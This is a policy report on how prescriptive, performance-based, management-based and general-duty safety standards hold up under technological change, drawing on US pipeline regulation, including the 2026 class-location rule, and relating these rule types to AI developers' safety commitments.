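# Performance-Based and Prescriptive Safety Standards Under Technological Change, and What They Imply for AI Safety Commitments

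## The kinds of safety standard and what it means for one to last

A safety standard is a rule meant to keep a technology from hurting people. Governments write many standards into law, engineering societies and trade associations write others, and companies sometimes adopt their own. A standard can specify how something must be built or operated, or it can specify a result and let the builder decide how to achieve it. The difference matters most when the technology changes, since a rule about steel pipes is of little use once pipes are made of plastic. Developers of artificial intelligence now make safety commitments about systems that change within months, and legislators have begun to write laws for them. Older industries have had decades to learn which rules keep working after the technology changes.

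US federal rules address the danger of an oil pipeline leaking or bursting in two ways. One is to specify the pipe. Under the design rules in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, new pipe must be made of carbon steel, low-alloy high-strength steel or alloy steel. The manufacturer must follow a written specification that sets the steel's chemistry, and each length of pipe 4½ inches or more across must be marked with its specification, size, and strength or grade. An inspector can check much of this by reading the markings.

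The other way is to test the finished line. According to the eCFR's *Pressure Testing*, an operator may not run a pipeline (some older ones excepted) until it has held at least 125 percent of its maximum operating pressure for four continuous hours without leaking. If nobody inspects the line by eye during the test, it must hold 110 percent for another four hours. The goal is a pipe that will not fail years from now, which nobody can observe during a test. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), which regulates these lines, considers the test a fair substitute because the extra pressure makes hidden defects leak during the test, and a pipe that survives has a proven margin against defects that grow later. A measurable thing that stands in for the harm is called a proxy.

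The steel rule is a prescriptive standard, also called a design standard, which means it requires a particular design, material, tool or action. The pressure test is a performance standard, or outcome-based standard, which means it requires a measurable result and leaves the method open. Real rules usually mix the two. The steel rule also requires that the pipe withstand the loads the operator expects, which is a result, and the testing rules mostly require water as the test medium, which is a method.

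### Four types of rule

Two categories, prescriptive and performance-based, are too few to classify safety regulations. PHMSA asked the US National Academies to compare the two types, which led to the Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018). The study committee had heard regulators, companies and unions describe the same regulations variously as "risk-based", "goal-based", "principle-based", "management-based" and "performance-based", so it dropped the labels and classified regulations by two features instead.

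The first feature is whether a rule commands a means or an end. The second is how much of the problem the rule takes on. Car safety regulations on lighting, braking and stability each deal with one contributor to crashes, whereas a rule can also take on the whole problem at once. Crossing the two features gives four types, which the National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter of the same report, illustrates with examples like these:

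| National Academies' label | Term used here | What the rule commands | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro-means | Prescriptive standard | An action aimed at one cause of harm | Build the pipeline from a specified grade of steel |
| Micro-ends | Performance standard | A result at one point on the way to harm | Show that everyone can leave the building within a set time |
| Macro-means | Management-based standard | A process for finding and controlling risks in general | Set up and run a safety management programme |
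| Macro-ends | General duty | Avoidance of the harm itself | Keep the workplace free from recognised hazards |

How much freedom a performance standard leaves is easy to see in another pipeline rule, the formula for the pressure at which a designer may plan to run a steel pipe:

P = (2St/D) × E × F

Here S is the yield strength of the steel (the stress at which it begins to deform permanently), t the wall thickness, D the outside diameter, E a factor for the quality of the seam and F a safety factor, normally 0.72. For a 24-inch seamless pipe, a 0.375-inch wall of steel rated at 52,000 pounds per square inch gives a limit of 1,170 pounds per square inch, and so does a 0.3-inch wall of steel rated at 65,000. The designer can therefore use either stronger steel or a thicker wall, but the formula can't be applied to a material that has no yield strength in this sense.

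A management-based standard requires a firm to study its own operations, work out what could go wrong, write a plan to control it, carry out the plan and later revise it. The regulator sets these steps but leaves their content to the firm. Regulators of pipelines and offshore drilling use such standards for dangers specific to one site, which no official could list in advance.

A general duty does not specify which steps to take. US workplace law requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious injury, and oil-spill law makes offshore operators pay for spills. Both influence behaviour through the prospect of a penalty. The National Academies give the example of a wet-floor sign, which maintenance staff put out so that nobody slips. Liability can produce that sort of precaution without any rule about signs.

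The two sets of terms do not match exactly in one case, US fuel-economy rules, which set an average for a carmaker's whole fleet. The National Academies count these among rules aimed at the whole problem, but this report still treats them as a performance standard because compliance depends on a measured number.

### Why "performance-based" misleads

Most of the committee began with the ordinary meaning of "performance-based", as in a rule that limits a power plant's sulfur emissions but lets the operator meet the limit by burning low-sulfur coal, installing scrubbers or getting more energy out of the same fuel. Then the committee found that PHMSA and the agency that regulates offshore drilling were using the term for their requirements that operators run management systems. Those requirements don't set a result, so an operator can comply fully without committing to keep ruptures below any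 particular number.

The Transportation Research Board committee guessed that the two kinds of rule share a name because both give firms some flexibility. Under an emissions limit, a firm may use any method that keeps its emissions within the limit. A management-based standard, however, requires the firm to do the prescribed analysis and planning even if its safety record is good. In that respect, it is closer to the steel specification.

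The meaning of "prescriptive" also varies. Some people who briefed the committee used it for any rule that left little room for choice, including emission-style limits that only one technology could meet. Even the National Academies' list of common labels puts "performance-based regulation" under two of the four types. It also lists "outcome-based" under liability, while a later chapter of the same report uses that term for measured results.

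The inconsistent labels matter because people draw conclusions from them. In *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, a presentation to PHMSA's advisory committees, Cary Coglianese (2019), a law professor who had sat on the committee, complained that these labels get in the way of evaluating regulation at all. They also make it hard to tell which rules last. Someone who reports that performance-based rules coped well with new technology may have studied measured limits or required planning, and there is no reason to assume that the two hold up equally well over time.

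### Four ways for a standard to fail

How long a standard remains in force is a poor test of its durability. The steel specification was last amended in 1998, and it has needed little attention because most pipelines are still made of steel, though that may be changing. The *Non Traditional Pipe Final Report* (2023) from INGAA, the trade association of US interstate gas pipeline companies, predicts that ageing lines and new cargoes such as hydrogen and carbon dioxide will require other materials.

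In the rest of this report, a standard is durable if, after the technology has changed, it still applies, still protects, can still be checked and does not block safer methods. A standard can therefore fail in four ways. This four-part division is the report's own, but the National Academies' *Considerations for Choosing a Regulatory Design* warns of some of the same dangers. It notes that prescriptive rules in fast-changing industries can become inapplicable or outdated, or keep out better technology. Non-steel pipe can illustrate all four failures.

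A new technology may fall outside a standard's scope. The federal pressure-test rules for oil pipelines apply only to steel pipelines, and so do the steel design rules. Neither covers a line made of fibreglass or reinforced polyethylene, so the performance standard has no wider reach here than the prescriptive one. According to FindLaw's *Transportation of hazardous liquid or carbon dioxide in pipelines*, an operator using another material must notify the regulator, who has 90 days to forbid the plan as unduly hazardous. But the regulator judges only one project at a time. PHMSA's *Statement of Policy for Transporting Hazardous Liquid and Carbon Dioxide* (2026) points to industry standards for several non-steel materials.

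A new technology may also meet the standard without being safe. Suppose PHMSA removed the word "steel" and applied the same four-hour test to polyethylene pipe, which it has not done. The strength of polyethylene under constant load depends on how long the load lasts. Engineers therefore test samples for 10,000 hours, about fourteen months, and project the result to 100,000 hours, more than eleven years, as *PE Gas Pipe Here Today Here Tomorrow* describes. ASTM International's current *Standard Test Method for Obtaining Hydrostatic Design Basis for Thermoplastic Pipe Materials* (2025) relies on the same kind of extrapolation. A polyethylene pipe could pass the four-hour test and still be too weak for a decade of service. The operator would have complied with the rule, but the test would no longer be a reliable proxy for safety.

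A third possibility is that nobody can check compliance any more. For some older lines, the US rules accept inspection with a tool that magnetises the pipe wall and detects where the magnetic field leaks out, instead of a pressure test. This method doesn't work on plastic, which can't be magnetised. INGAA accordingly expects new pipe materials to need new monitoring techniques. Even simple measurements can become ambiguous. FlexSteel USA, which makes a layered composite pipe, told PHMSA that the agency had never directly addressed how to measure the outside diameter of such a pipe. For steel pipe, the figure comes from the mill's records and excludes any coating, but it is unclear which layers of a composite pipe should count towards its diameter.

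The last failure is that the standard blocks a safer method. East Tennessee Natural Gas wanted to slide a composite pipe inside 0.64 miles of existing line in Roanoke County, Virginia. It needed a special permit, and the one that PHMSA (2023) granted runs for ten years and lists nine sections of the pipeline code. This doesn't prove the composite was safer than steel, but a company with a clearly safer pipe would have faced the same procedure. Regulators can reduce this problem with an equivalency clause, which lets a firm replace a required method with another shown to be at least as safe. The National Academies note that the regulator must then decide whether the firm or the government bears the burden of proof.

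Some of these failures are easier to notice than others. A company that cannot use its new pipe will complain, and one whose pipe fits no rule will probably ask what to do. But when a product passes a test that no longer shows whether it is safe, every report says there is no problem. That failure, the second of the four, is therefore the most dangerous and the hardest to find in the record before an accident.

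All four are effects of technical change on a standard. A regulator can also weaken a standard when the technology has not changed, for example by lowering a pipeline's required test pressure because operators object to the cost. The public ends up with less protection in either case, but the remedies differ, because better drafting might have saved a rule that technology overtook but does little for one that the regulator no longer wants to keep.

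### The same types in AI commitments

Applying the framework to AI requires some vocabulary. An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights by adjusting them little by little as the model works through enormous amounts of data or practice. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Architecture is the model's internal structure, as distinct from how developers train it or what people use it for. A deployment surface is a channel through which the model acts or people reach it, such as a chat product, an agent with access to tools, use inside the developer's own offices, or weights that anyone can download. Each of these can change while the others stay the same.

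A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Such policies typically rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to give real help to someone building a biological weapon.

The National Academies study defines a regulation as a binding command and excludes voluntary programmes, so it does not cover documents like these. But its two distinctions concern what a rule requires, and a company can set itself any of the four kinds of rule. It can promise to encrypt its weights (prescriptive), to release no model that fails a stated test (performance), to carry out a risk assessment before every launch (management-based), or never to cause a catastrophe (general duty).

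Enforcement does not carry over as easily to a company's voluntary commitments. A regulator monitors compliance with a legal rule and punishes breaches, and a general duty depends especially on that penalty. A company's promise to avoid catastrophe has no penalty unless a law or contract supplies one. Voluntary commitments can also be easier to revise. A federal agency may need a lengthy rulemaking to update an obsolete requirement, while a developer can replace its safety framework by publishing a new one, so it can quickly fix an outdated commitment or drop an inconvenient one.

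## What theory predicts about which form lasts

Most theorists of regulation expect prescriptive standards to age fastest. A rule that requires a particular device reflects the technology available when officials wrote it. According to the National Academies, a prescriptive regulation can accommodate later technology only if the regulator grants waivers or amends the rule. Amendment is slow in the United States, where an agency generally has to publish its proposal, invite comments and explain how it took them into account. Adopting a regularly updated industry standard doesn't help much, because the agency must ordinarily amend its own rule before a new edition applies.

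A performance standard avoids this problem by not specifying the method. When a company drills an oil well, it lines the hole with steel casing and pumps cement around it, and the casing has to sit in the middle of the hole for the cement to work. A 2016 US rule requires adequate centring but not the bow-type device that the industry conventionally uses, so an engineer with a better device can use it without a waiver.

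Performance-based and prescriptive standards can look almost identical until the technology changes. Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues (2019), in *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards*, quote a US court that saw little difference between requiring cars to have lights and requiring that drivers be able to see in the dark. They reply that infrared equipment may one day be cheaper than lights. Only the second rule would allow the switch.

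Governments have largely accepted this reasoning. Since 1993, US presidents have told agencies to specify performance objectives where feasible. *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation* (Decker 2018) reports a common view that goals-based regulation, which includes broad principles as well as measured results, suits fast-moving sectors best. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Nash 2003) summarises a workshop of officials and researchers who thought that performance standards could also cope with new hazards, which rules tied to one technology generally cannot. But *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese 2017) describes the case for performance standards as largely theoretical. Coglianese and Lori Bennear also wrote, in The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*, that they knew of no systematic comparison of the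 two forms on the same problem.

The standard argument also covers only part of what durability requires. It shows that a performance standard is less likely to block a safer method or to become irrelevant when firms abandon an old method. It gives no reason to think that a new method that passes the test will be safe, or that anyone will be able to check whether it is.

### What each form needs to stay constant

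Every standard rests on some assumption, and it stops working when that assumption no longer holds. For a prescriptive standard, the assumption is that the required method provides safety. US and Canadian regulators, for example, require pipeline operators to install cathodic protection, a low-voltage current that keeps buried steel from corroding. The rule is a good one for steel because the method is well understood and works under a wide range of conditions. The same current would not protect a polyethylene pipe, but an inspector could still confirm that the operator had installed the system.

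The link can also weaken because the danger changes, even if the method works as well as ever. Rules that prevent ordinary injuries on an offshore platform may have little effect on explosions and capsizings. As drilling has moved into deeper water with more complex equipment, the causes of such disasters have changed, and regulators have sometimes found them harder to identify.

A performance standard lasts only if its proxy keeps tracking the harm and someone can measure that proxy. The US limit on mercury from power plants meets both conditions, because mercury damages health whichever furnace it came from and instruments can measure it in the flue gas. US air bag rules had a weaker proxy, as Coglianese recounts in The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017). The original test used dummies the size of an average adult man, and air bags that passed it turned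 out to endanger children and smaller adults.

A proxy is less reliable when new methods are available, because the regulator can't know in advance which ones firms will choose. Headlights, for instance, also let pedestrians see a car coming. A rule requiring only that drivers be able to see in the dark would unintentionally lose that protection once carmakers switched to infrared. A required method can provide benefits that its drafters never wrote down, while a performance standard preserves only the ones they thought to measure. US regulators learned this when they required medicine bottles to have caps that children couldn't open. Manufacturers complied with caps that many adults also found hard to open, and some frustrated adults left the bottles open, which increased the risk of poisoning.

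A regulator may set limits on whatever is easiest to measure, even if it has little to do with the harm. The National Academies call this the "streetlight effect". Firms can also exploit the test used to check compliance, as Volkswagen did with US diesel emissions limits for seven years.

Management-based standards specify neither a device nor a measurement, so new technology can make little in them obsolete. They depend on the firm's diligence and on an outsider's ability to judge it. Research reviewed by the National Academies suggests that this diligence often fades. Required planning gets managers to look at problems they had ignored, but once they have fixed the easier ones, the planning can turn into paperwork, which some people in the offshore industry call "pencil-whipping".

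Judging a company's risk management is also much harder than checking that a valve is installed. The US offshore regulator had about 125 inspectors for more than 2,000 facilities, which was workable when they followed checklists. Canada's pipeline regulator reported that a single audit of an operator's management system could take nearly a year. New technology probably makes such audits harder still, since an auditor who doesn't understand the equipment can confirm that a plan exists but not that it is adequate.

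A general duty is the form least tied to a particular technology. An employer's duty to remove recognised hazards applies to a robot as much as to a lathe. Its effectiveness depends on victims or the government being able to trace harm to a firm, and on the firm being able to pay for it. Oil spills are easy to trace because they are hard to hide. Payment is less certain, because a catastrophe can cost more than the company is worth and the law sometimes caps liability, as it does for nuclear accidents. Managers may also discount losses that would occur after they leave the job. A technology that spreads responsibility over many firms, or makes the worst possible accident larger, therefore weakens a general duty even if its wording stays the same.

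Across the four forms, the text of the rule depends less and less on the technology, but someone still has to understand the technology. Officials do this work when they draft a prescriptive rule. With a management-based standard or a general duty, much of it falls to auditors and courts, who must repeat it for every new case.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how a prescriptive standard can lose its effect while every firm complies. Suppose that a technology would cause 100 units of harm a year without regulation: 80 through routes that the regulator knows about and 20 through others. The regulator requires a safeguard that stops 90 percent of the harm on the known routes. The share of all harm that it removes is its effectiveness multiplied by the share of the risk it covers:

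0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72

The safeguard removes 72 units and leaves 28. Then the technology changes. Total harm without regulation is still 100 units, but the known routes now account for only 50 of them:

0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45

The safeguard still works just as well on the routes it covers, but it now leaves 55 units of harm, almost twice as many as before.

A performance standard could have capped total harm at 28 units. If its test covers every route, firms must now cut harm by another 27 units, by whatever means they like, and the public is as safe as before. But suppose the test covers only the routes the regulator knew about, and caps harm on those at 8 units, the amount the safeguard originally left. The change has reduced the uncontrolled harm on those routes from 80 units to 50, so a firm can comply by removing 42 units, while the safeguard would have removed 45.

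| Rule | Harm left before the change | Harm left after the change |
|---|---:|---:|
| Required safeguard | 28 | 55 |
| Limit of 28 units, tested on all routes | 28 | 28 |
| Limit of 8 units, tested on known routes only | 28 | 58 |

The performance standard with the narrow test does slightly worse than the prescriptive one, because firms can relax their efforts on the old routes and still pass. If the performance standard required a 90 percent reduction on those routes instead of a fixed amount, the two would tie. The advantage of a performance standard in this example comes entirely from the breadth of its test, but a regulator is least likely to have a test ready for a new route to harm.

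### How performance standards differ from one another

Performance standards vary in more ways than the breadth of the test. Coglianese identifies six dimensions: how specific the required outcome is, how close it lies to the regulator's real goal, how performance is determined, what the required level is based on, which firms or facilities the rule targets, and who has to prove compliance. He warns policymakers not to assume that all performance standards will work alike. He is writing about how well the standards work in general, but most of these dimensions also affect how long a standard lasts.

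A more specific rule leaves less to an inspector's judgement but may stop working when technology changes. In an example from Coglianese and Nash, a railway rule can require that plants beside the track not become a fire hazard or obstruct visibility, or it can require that they stay at least three feet away. If faster trains needed longer sightlines, the first version would still require clear visibility, but three feet might not be enough to provide it. US rules for commercial space flight similarly require crew members to demonstrate that they can withstand the stresses of space flight well enough to do their jobs without endangering the public. As Montgomery and colleagues point out, a crew travelling by balloon might not have to prove that it can tolerate high acceleration. The requirement can therefore vary with the vehicle, but the rule doesn't specify what counts as a successful demonstration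 or how many times a crew member must pass.

Closeness to the goal matters because each step between the proxy and the harm can fail. A rule against injuries from plane crashes stays relevant whatever the aircraft, while a rule that requires enough engine power to climb quickly covers only one contributor to safety. But the closer measure is often impractical. A regulator who wants to prevent rare catastrophes can't wait to count them, and has to find an event that reliably precedes them.

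Officials can measure performance, as with a monitor in a smokestack, or predict it, as with a computer simulation of a nuclear plant. Prediction is sometimes the only option, but participants in the 2002 workshop noted that regulators may then prescribe the modelling method in detail. That can bring back many of the drawbacks of a prescriptive standard. A model built for one reactor design may also be inaccurate for another.

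How well a limit lasts also depends on its basis. Some limits are based on a judgement about acceptable risk, and others on what known technology can achieve. The second kind becomes lax as the technology improves, unless somebody tightens it. Targeting has a similar weakness when a rule sets different levels for facilities of different ages or sizes, because a new kind of facility may fit none of the categories.

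The burden of proof probably matters most when a technology is new and little is known about it. Even if two standards set the same limits, one that requires the firm to prove compliance keeps an untested design off the market until there is evidence, while one that requires the regulator to prove a violation allows the design to be sold in the meantime.

### When a limit leaves only one way to comply

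A performance standard may also offer no real choice of technology. In 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cut its limit on nitrogen oxides by nearly 90 percent for new heavy-duty diesel engines. Most manufacturers had to adopt catalytic converters, which the National Academies describe as the only way to meet the new limit at the time. According to MECA's *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, the cut took effect in stages, with half of new diesel truck engines needing nitrogen oxide exhaust controls from the 2007 model year and all of them from 2010.

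Truck buyers could buy earlier models, even if engine makers had no alternative. NADA, a trade association for vehicle dealers, reported that orders surged before the 2007 and 2010 models arrived, as customers tried to avoid the higher prices and poorer performance of compliant trucks. In 2012, the EPA also allowed makers of the heaviest diesel engines to exceed the nitrogen oxide standard if they paid a penalty.

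Writing a rule as a performance limit can help it last, even if only one device can meet the limit at first. The National Academies point out that such a limit may allow other methods later, without a waiver or an amendment. An electric truck, for example, has no exhaust, so it would satisfy a limit on exhaust emissions without a catalytic converter, but a rule requiring converters on all trucks would need an exception for it. The White House budget office has called it misleading to describe a rule as a performance standard if there is only one feasible way to meet it, which is a fair description of the choice firms have on the day the rule takes effect but not of the choices they may have later.

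### Rules that change the technology

Ashford, Ayers and Stone (1985), in *Using Regulation to Change the Market for Innovation*, argue that regulation itself causes much of the technological change that the discussion so far has treated as independent of it. They distinguish innovation, the first commercially successful use of a new idea, from diffusion, the spread of existing technology. In their account, detailed specification standards spread the best current technology quickly but may discourage anyone from improving on it. They identify stringency as the most important influence on innovation.

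Ashford and his co-authors reviewed ten US regulations of toxic substances. When regulators banned chlorofluorocarbons from aerosol cans in 1978 to protect the ozone layer, firms outside the chemical industry developed a pump that needed no propellant and cost less. When the government effectively banned lead from household paint, manufacturers used more of the substitutes they already had. Both rules were very strict, so stringency alone doesn't guarantee innovation. Ashford and his co-authors still consider it necessary, because firms may be able to meet a lax rule without innovating. The asbestos industry could meet a workplace limit of 2 fibres per cubic centimetre with existing equipment. They thought a limit of 0.1, the lowest level that instruments could detect, would have pushed the industry towards substitutes.

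The evidence is suggestive at best. Ashford and colleagues concede that their account of the ten cases is somewhat subjective, and they did not test their model statistically against the newer ones. If they are right, however, we cannot tell from a prescriptive standard's long life alone whether the required method is still the best or whether the requirement removed the incentive to look for a better one.

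Their cases also show a weakness of bans. A ban is a prescriptive rule, since it forbids a particular material, but it leaves every alternative open, including harmful ones. PCBs are toxic compounds that were once common in electrical equipment. Their substitutes were more flammable in capacitors, so manufacturers had to add a pressure switch to prevent explosions. Oil companies replaced the lead in petrol with a manganese compound that plugged catalytic converters, so the EPA had to prohibit that too.

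Waivers, one of the two ways to adapt a prescriptive rule, have a mixed reputation for encouraging new methods. US clean air and clean water law let some firms miss a pollution standard temporarily while they developed a better technique. Ashford and colleagues found little data on these waivers but saw signs that they had encouraged only minimal innovation. Firms complained that they had too little time, and they risked penalties if the new technique failed.

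### Problem, industry and regulator

All this makes it hard to rank the four forms by durability. The Transportation Research Board committee objected to "simplistic lists of generic advantages and disadvantages", and the National Academies propose a different starting point, which they write as a function:

Outcome = f [regulatory design, (problem, industry, regulator)]

This formula expresses the claim that the same design will produce different results in different settings, though nobody can calculate it. The problem matters because a prescriptive standard needs a well-understood cause and a trusted remedy, and the industry matters because one required method suits similar firms better than varied ones. The regulator matters too, since a standard that its staff can't enforce will do little, however well it suits the problem and the industry. The framework lists sixteen considerations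 under these three headings, and technological diversity and the rate of change together count as just one.

The other fifteen can outweigh it. When the US pipeline regulator extended management-based rules to local gas networks, many of the hundreds of small utilities affected complained that they lacked the engineers to design their own programmes, and preferred prescriptive rules. Decker likewise finds that some regulators keep detailed rules where hazards are obvious, risks are high or uncertainty must be as low as possible.

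These considerations conflict most in a young industry. Its methods change quickly, which counts against prescriptive standards, but its accidents may be too few or too poorly understood for regulators to identify a good proxy. Its regulator may not yet have staff who can judge a management plan, and its firms may be too small to pay for the worst harm they could cause. But regulators rarely have to choose a single form. The US offshore agency enforces specific rules for hazards it understands well and also requires operators to run safety management systems to deal with whatever those rules miss.

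## Pipelines and offshore oil: how technical rules aged

One US pipeline rule is old enough to test some of these predictions. It lowers the pressure allowed in a gas pipeline where more people live nearby, using four numbers that have not changed since 1955. Operators can now learn far more about a buried pipe than they could when engineers chose those numbers, and in January 2026 the regulator gave them a new way to comply.

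### Counting the houses along a pipeline

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published the first industry safety standard devoted to gas pipelines in 1952. According to PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2026), the Federal Register notice that announced the new rule, the 1955 edition divided the land along a pipeline into four classes by population. Class 1 covered deserts, grazing land and farms, and Class 4 covered districts full of buildings with four or more storeys. Pipelines in the higher classes needed a larger safety margin.

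The 1955 code fixed a pipeline's class at the time of construction, so it did not account for suburbs built around the line later. Under the 1968 edition, if the population had risen enough to change the class, the operator had to rely on an earlier pressure test, run a new one, lower the pressure or replace the pipe. This first major revision responded to population growth around existing pipelines, not to a change in pipeline technology.

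Federal regulators adopted the system in 1970 with a different way of counting. Imagine a frame one mile long that slides along the pipeline and reaches 220 yards to either side. The class depends mainly on how many occupied buildings fall inside the frame, although a playground or other gathering place within 100 yards of the line is enough for Class 3. The class then enters a formula much like the one for oil pipelines:

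Design pressure = (2 × yield strength × wall thickness ÷ diameter) × class factor × joint factor × temperature factor

The joint factor reflects the quality of the seam, and the temperature factor lowers the limit for gas hotter than 250°F. The class factors in the eCFR's *Pipe Design* are still the four from 1955. Take a pipe 30 inches across with a 0.375-inch wall of steel rated at 52,000 pounds per square inch (psi), and set the joint and temperature factors to 1. The part in brackets comes to 1,300 psi, the pressure at which the steel would reach its yield strength. The class factor then determines how much of that the operator may use:

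| Class | Surroundings | Class factor | Design pressure |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10 or fewer buildings | 0.72 | 936 psi |
| 2 | 11 to 45 buildings | 0.60 | 780 psi |
| 3 | 46 or more buildings | 0.50 | 650 psi |
| 4 | Mostly buildings of four or more storeys | 0.40 | 520 psi |

Every row describes the same pipe. If farmland becomes a housing estate and the class rises from 1 to 3, the design pressure falls from 936 to 650 psi. To keep the design pressure at 936 psi in Class 3, the operator would need a 0.54-inch wall or steel rated at about 75,000 psi.

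A pressure test can restore some of the lost operating pressure. Under the eCFR's *Change in class location*, an existing pipe in Class 3 may run at two-thirds of a pressure that it has held for eight hours, up to 60 percent of its yield strength. For the example pipe, that means 780 psi after a test at about 1,170. No test could justify 936 psi, because that exceeds the 60 percent cap. The test would also have to reach about 1,400 psi, enough to deform the steel permanently.

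Operators whose pipe moved up two classes therefore had to lower the pressure or install new pipe. They typically chose new pipe, because growing towns tend to need more gas. A utility in Illinois said one such change could cost more than $1 million, according to PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2020), the proposal that led to the new rule.

### What inspection tools changed

Requiring new pipe made sense in 1970 because, as PHMSA explains, the industry had no technology for determining the condition of pipe in the ground. A thicker wall or a lower pressure left some safety margin for corrosion and cracks that nobody could detect.

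In-line inspection gradually made those defects visible. An operator sends a device called a "smart pig" through the pipeline with the gas, and it records flaws in the wall. The first ones, in the 1960s, could detect lost metal only in the bottom quarter of the pipe, and their batteries lasted for 30 miles at most. Modern tools can measure cracks to within a millimetre with 90 percent certainty and the depth of corrosion to within a tenth of the wall thickness with 80 percent certainty. PHMSA takes these figures from a manufacturer's brochures, so they may somewhat overstate the tools' accuracy.

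Inspection also finds defects that a pressure test misses, since a test reveals only those severe enough to make the pipe fail during the test. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, counted 663 repairs per 1,000 miles of pipe assessed with in-line tools, compared with 35 per 1,000 miles assessed with pressure tests. The inspected lines may have been in worse condition to begin with, but the gap is very large.

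But the tools have limits. One that measures corrosion magnetically can miss tight cracks and cannot measure dents accurately, so the operator has to know which dangers to look for before choosing a tool. In 2024, about a quarter of US gas transmission mileage still could not accommodate the tools.

PHMSA built a new kind of regulation, a management-based standard, around these inspections. In 2003, after a series of accidents, including an explosion near Carlsbad, New Mexico, that killed 12 people, it required operators of gas transmission lines to practise integrity management. Wherever a failure would do the most harm, the operator must analyse the threats to its pipelines, inspect the pipelines at intervals, repair any defects it finds and check whether the programme is working.

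A year later, PHMSA published criteria for waiving the class-location rule. An operator could keep the old pressure after the population had grown if it applied integrity management to the pipe and met extra conditions. The agency has since issued 46 of these waivers, called special permits, and refused about half of the requests. The first permits had no expiry date, those issued from 2008 lasted five years, and the current ones last ten.

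### The 2026 rule

The final rule of 14 January 2026 made the permit conditions a standing option for any operator whose pipe qualifies. The example pipe could stay at 936 psi in Class 3, because the rule lets pipe designed for Class 1 run at up to 72 percent of its yield strength.

In return, the operator must inspect the pipe within 24 months, repair serious defects and show that the line has passed a test at 1.25 times its maximum operating pressure. It also needs reliable records of the pipe's dimensions and strength, and valves on both sides that can shut off the gas after a rupture. From then on, it must patrol the route every month, survey for leaks four times a year and recount the buildings annually.

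The rule bars operators from using the new option on pipe without a protective coating, pipe with wrinkles from an old bending method, or pipe with weaker types of seam. It also excludes a segment if cracking has caused a leak or rupture there, or in similar pipe within five miles. If a pipe leaks or ruptures in service after the operator has chosen the new option, the operator must go back to one of the older methods.

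PHMSA supports the rule mainly by saying that no pipe under a class-location permit has ever leaked or ruptured, and that the new option should save $461 million a year after its costs. Both claims need some caution. In 2020 the agency expected a narrower proposal to save only $55 million to $86 million a year. Trade associations estimated at about the same time that operators were spending $200 million to $300 million a year on these replacements. The final rule covers more pipe than the proposal did, but the increase in estimated savings is still large.

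The NTSB warned against reading too much into the safety record, because so little pipe was under permit, and a rough calculation bears this out. The permits covered about 100 miles in 2020. The Transportation Research Board reports an average of 280 significant failures a year on all US pipelines between 2006 and 2015, and about 500,000 miles of long-distance transmission lines. Suppose that every one of those failures had happened on transmission lines, which overstates their failure rate. Then 100 miles of ordinary transmission pipe would have had about one failure in twenty years:

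(280 ÷ 500,000) × 100 × 20 ≈ 1.1

Even on that assumption, there is about a one-in-three chance of seeing no failures. The clean record is reassuring, but it could have occurred even if the permits had achieved nothing.

Others doubted whether operators would manage the pipe well enough. Several state regulators pointed to poor decisions by companies that already practised integrity management, including the one whose oil line ruptured in Marshall, Michigan, in 2010. The Pipeline Safety Trust, an advocacy group, preferred to keep the design rule as a backstop and grant exceptions case by case. Accufacts, a pipeline consultancy, noted that some pipes had ruptured soon after an inspection tool passed through them. It still supported the 2020 proposal because it added prescriptive requirements.

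### The assumption in the formula

The class-location formula has most of the features that are supposed to make a standard last. A designer can use stronger steel or a thicker wall without a waiver. The rule still applies to steel gas pipelines and provides a margin of safety, and an inspector can check it by counting buildings and reading the pipe's records. But it could not take account of better information. A Class 3 pipe that an operator had just inspected from end to end got the same factor of 0.50 as one that nobody had inspected in decades.

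So although the formula left the choice of steel open, it relied on an assumption about what anyone could know about a buried pipe. That assumption was reasonable in 1955 and 1970. When it stopped being true, the rule began to block a method that may be just as safe, and for more than twenty years operators could use it only with a special permit.

The class factors do more than make up for ignorance, though, because inspection makes a rupture less likely but doesn't give people more time to get away. PHMSA told Congress in 2016 that integrity management did not justify abolishing the classes, and it has kept Class 4 out of the new option. In the 2020 proposal, PHMSA reasoned that if thinner pipe ruptured in such a crowded place, people nearby would have no chance to escape.

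It is also hard to say how much technology drove the 2026 change. Better inspection made the alternative possible, but the industry had been asking for it since the early 2000s, and the official benefits are mostly savings. The final conditions were also easier to meet than the proposed ones. For example, the proposal would have excluded pipe with a poor coating, while the final rule gives the operator two years to survey the coating and fix it. I would call the change mainly an update, since operators have to do a lot of new work in exchange for the higher pressure, but cost clearly influenced the terms.

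### What integrity management costs

The new option works only as well as the integrity management it relies on, which both operators and inspectors have found difficult. PHMSA had expected operators to become skilled at modelling risk and the skill to spread quickly through the industry. According to the National Academies, it spread more slowly, and the agency had to develop its own expertise and set up working groups with companies. Officials told the Transportation Research Board committee that many operators still used simplistic methods and could not tell whether their programmes were reducing risk.

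The NTSB found similar problems in three investigations of severe accidents since 2010, including that year's gas explosion in San Bruno, California, which killed eight people. It concluded that a good programme requires expertise in engineering, materials science, mapping, data management and statistics, and that operators often lacked it. A 2016 evaluation for the Department of Transportation found no clear evidence of the safety gains that officials had expected.

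Inspectors who had been trained to work through a checklist, such as confirming that a valve was the right type and worked, now had to judge whether a company understood its own risks. Some complained that the requirements were "subjective". PHMSA's pipeline office had about 270 staff in 2016, roughly half of them inspectors, and it struggled to compete with industry salaries. State employees carried out about 80 percent of all pipeline inspections, and many had no training in auditing.

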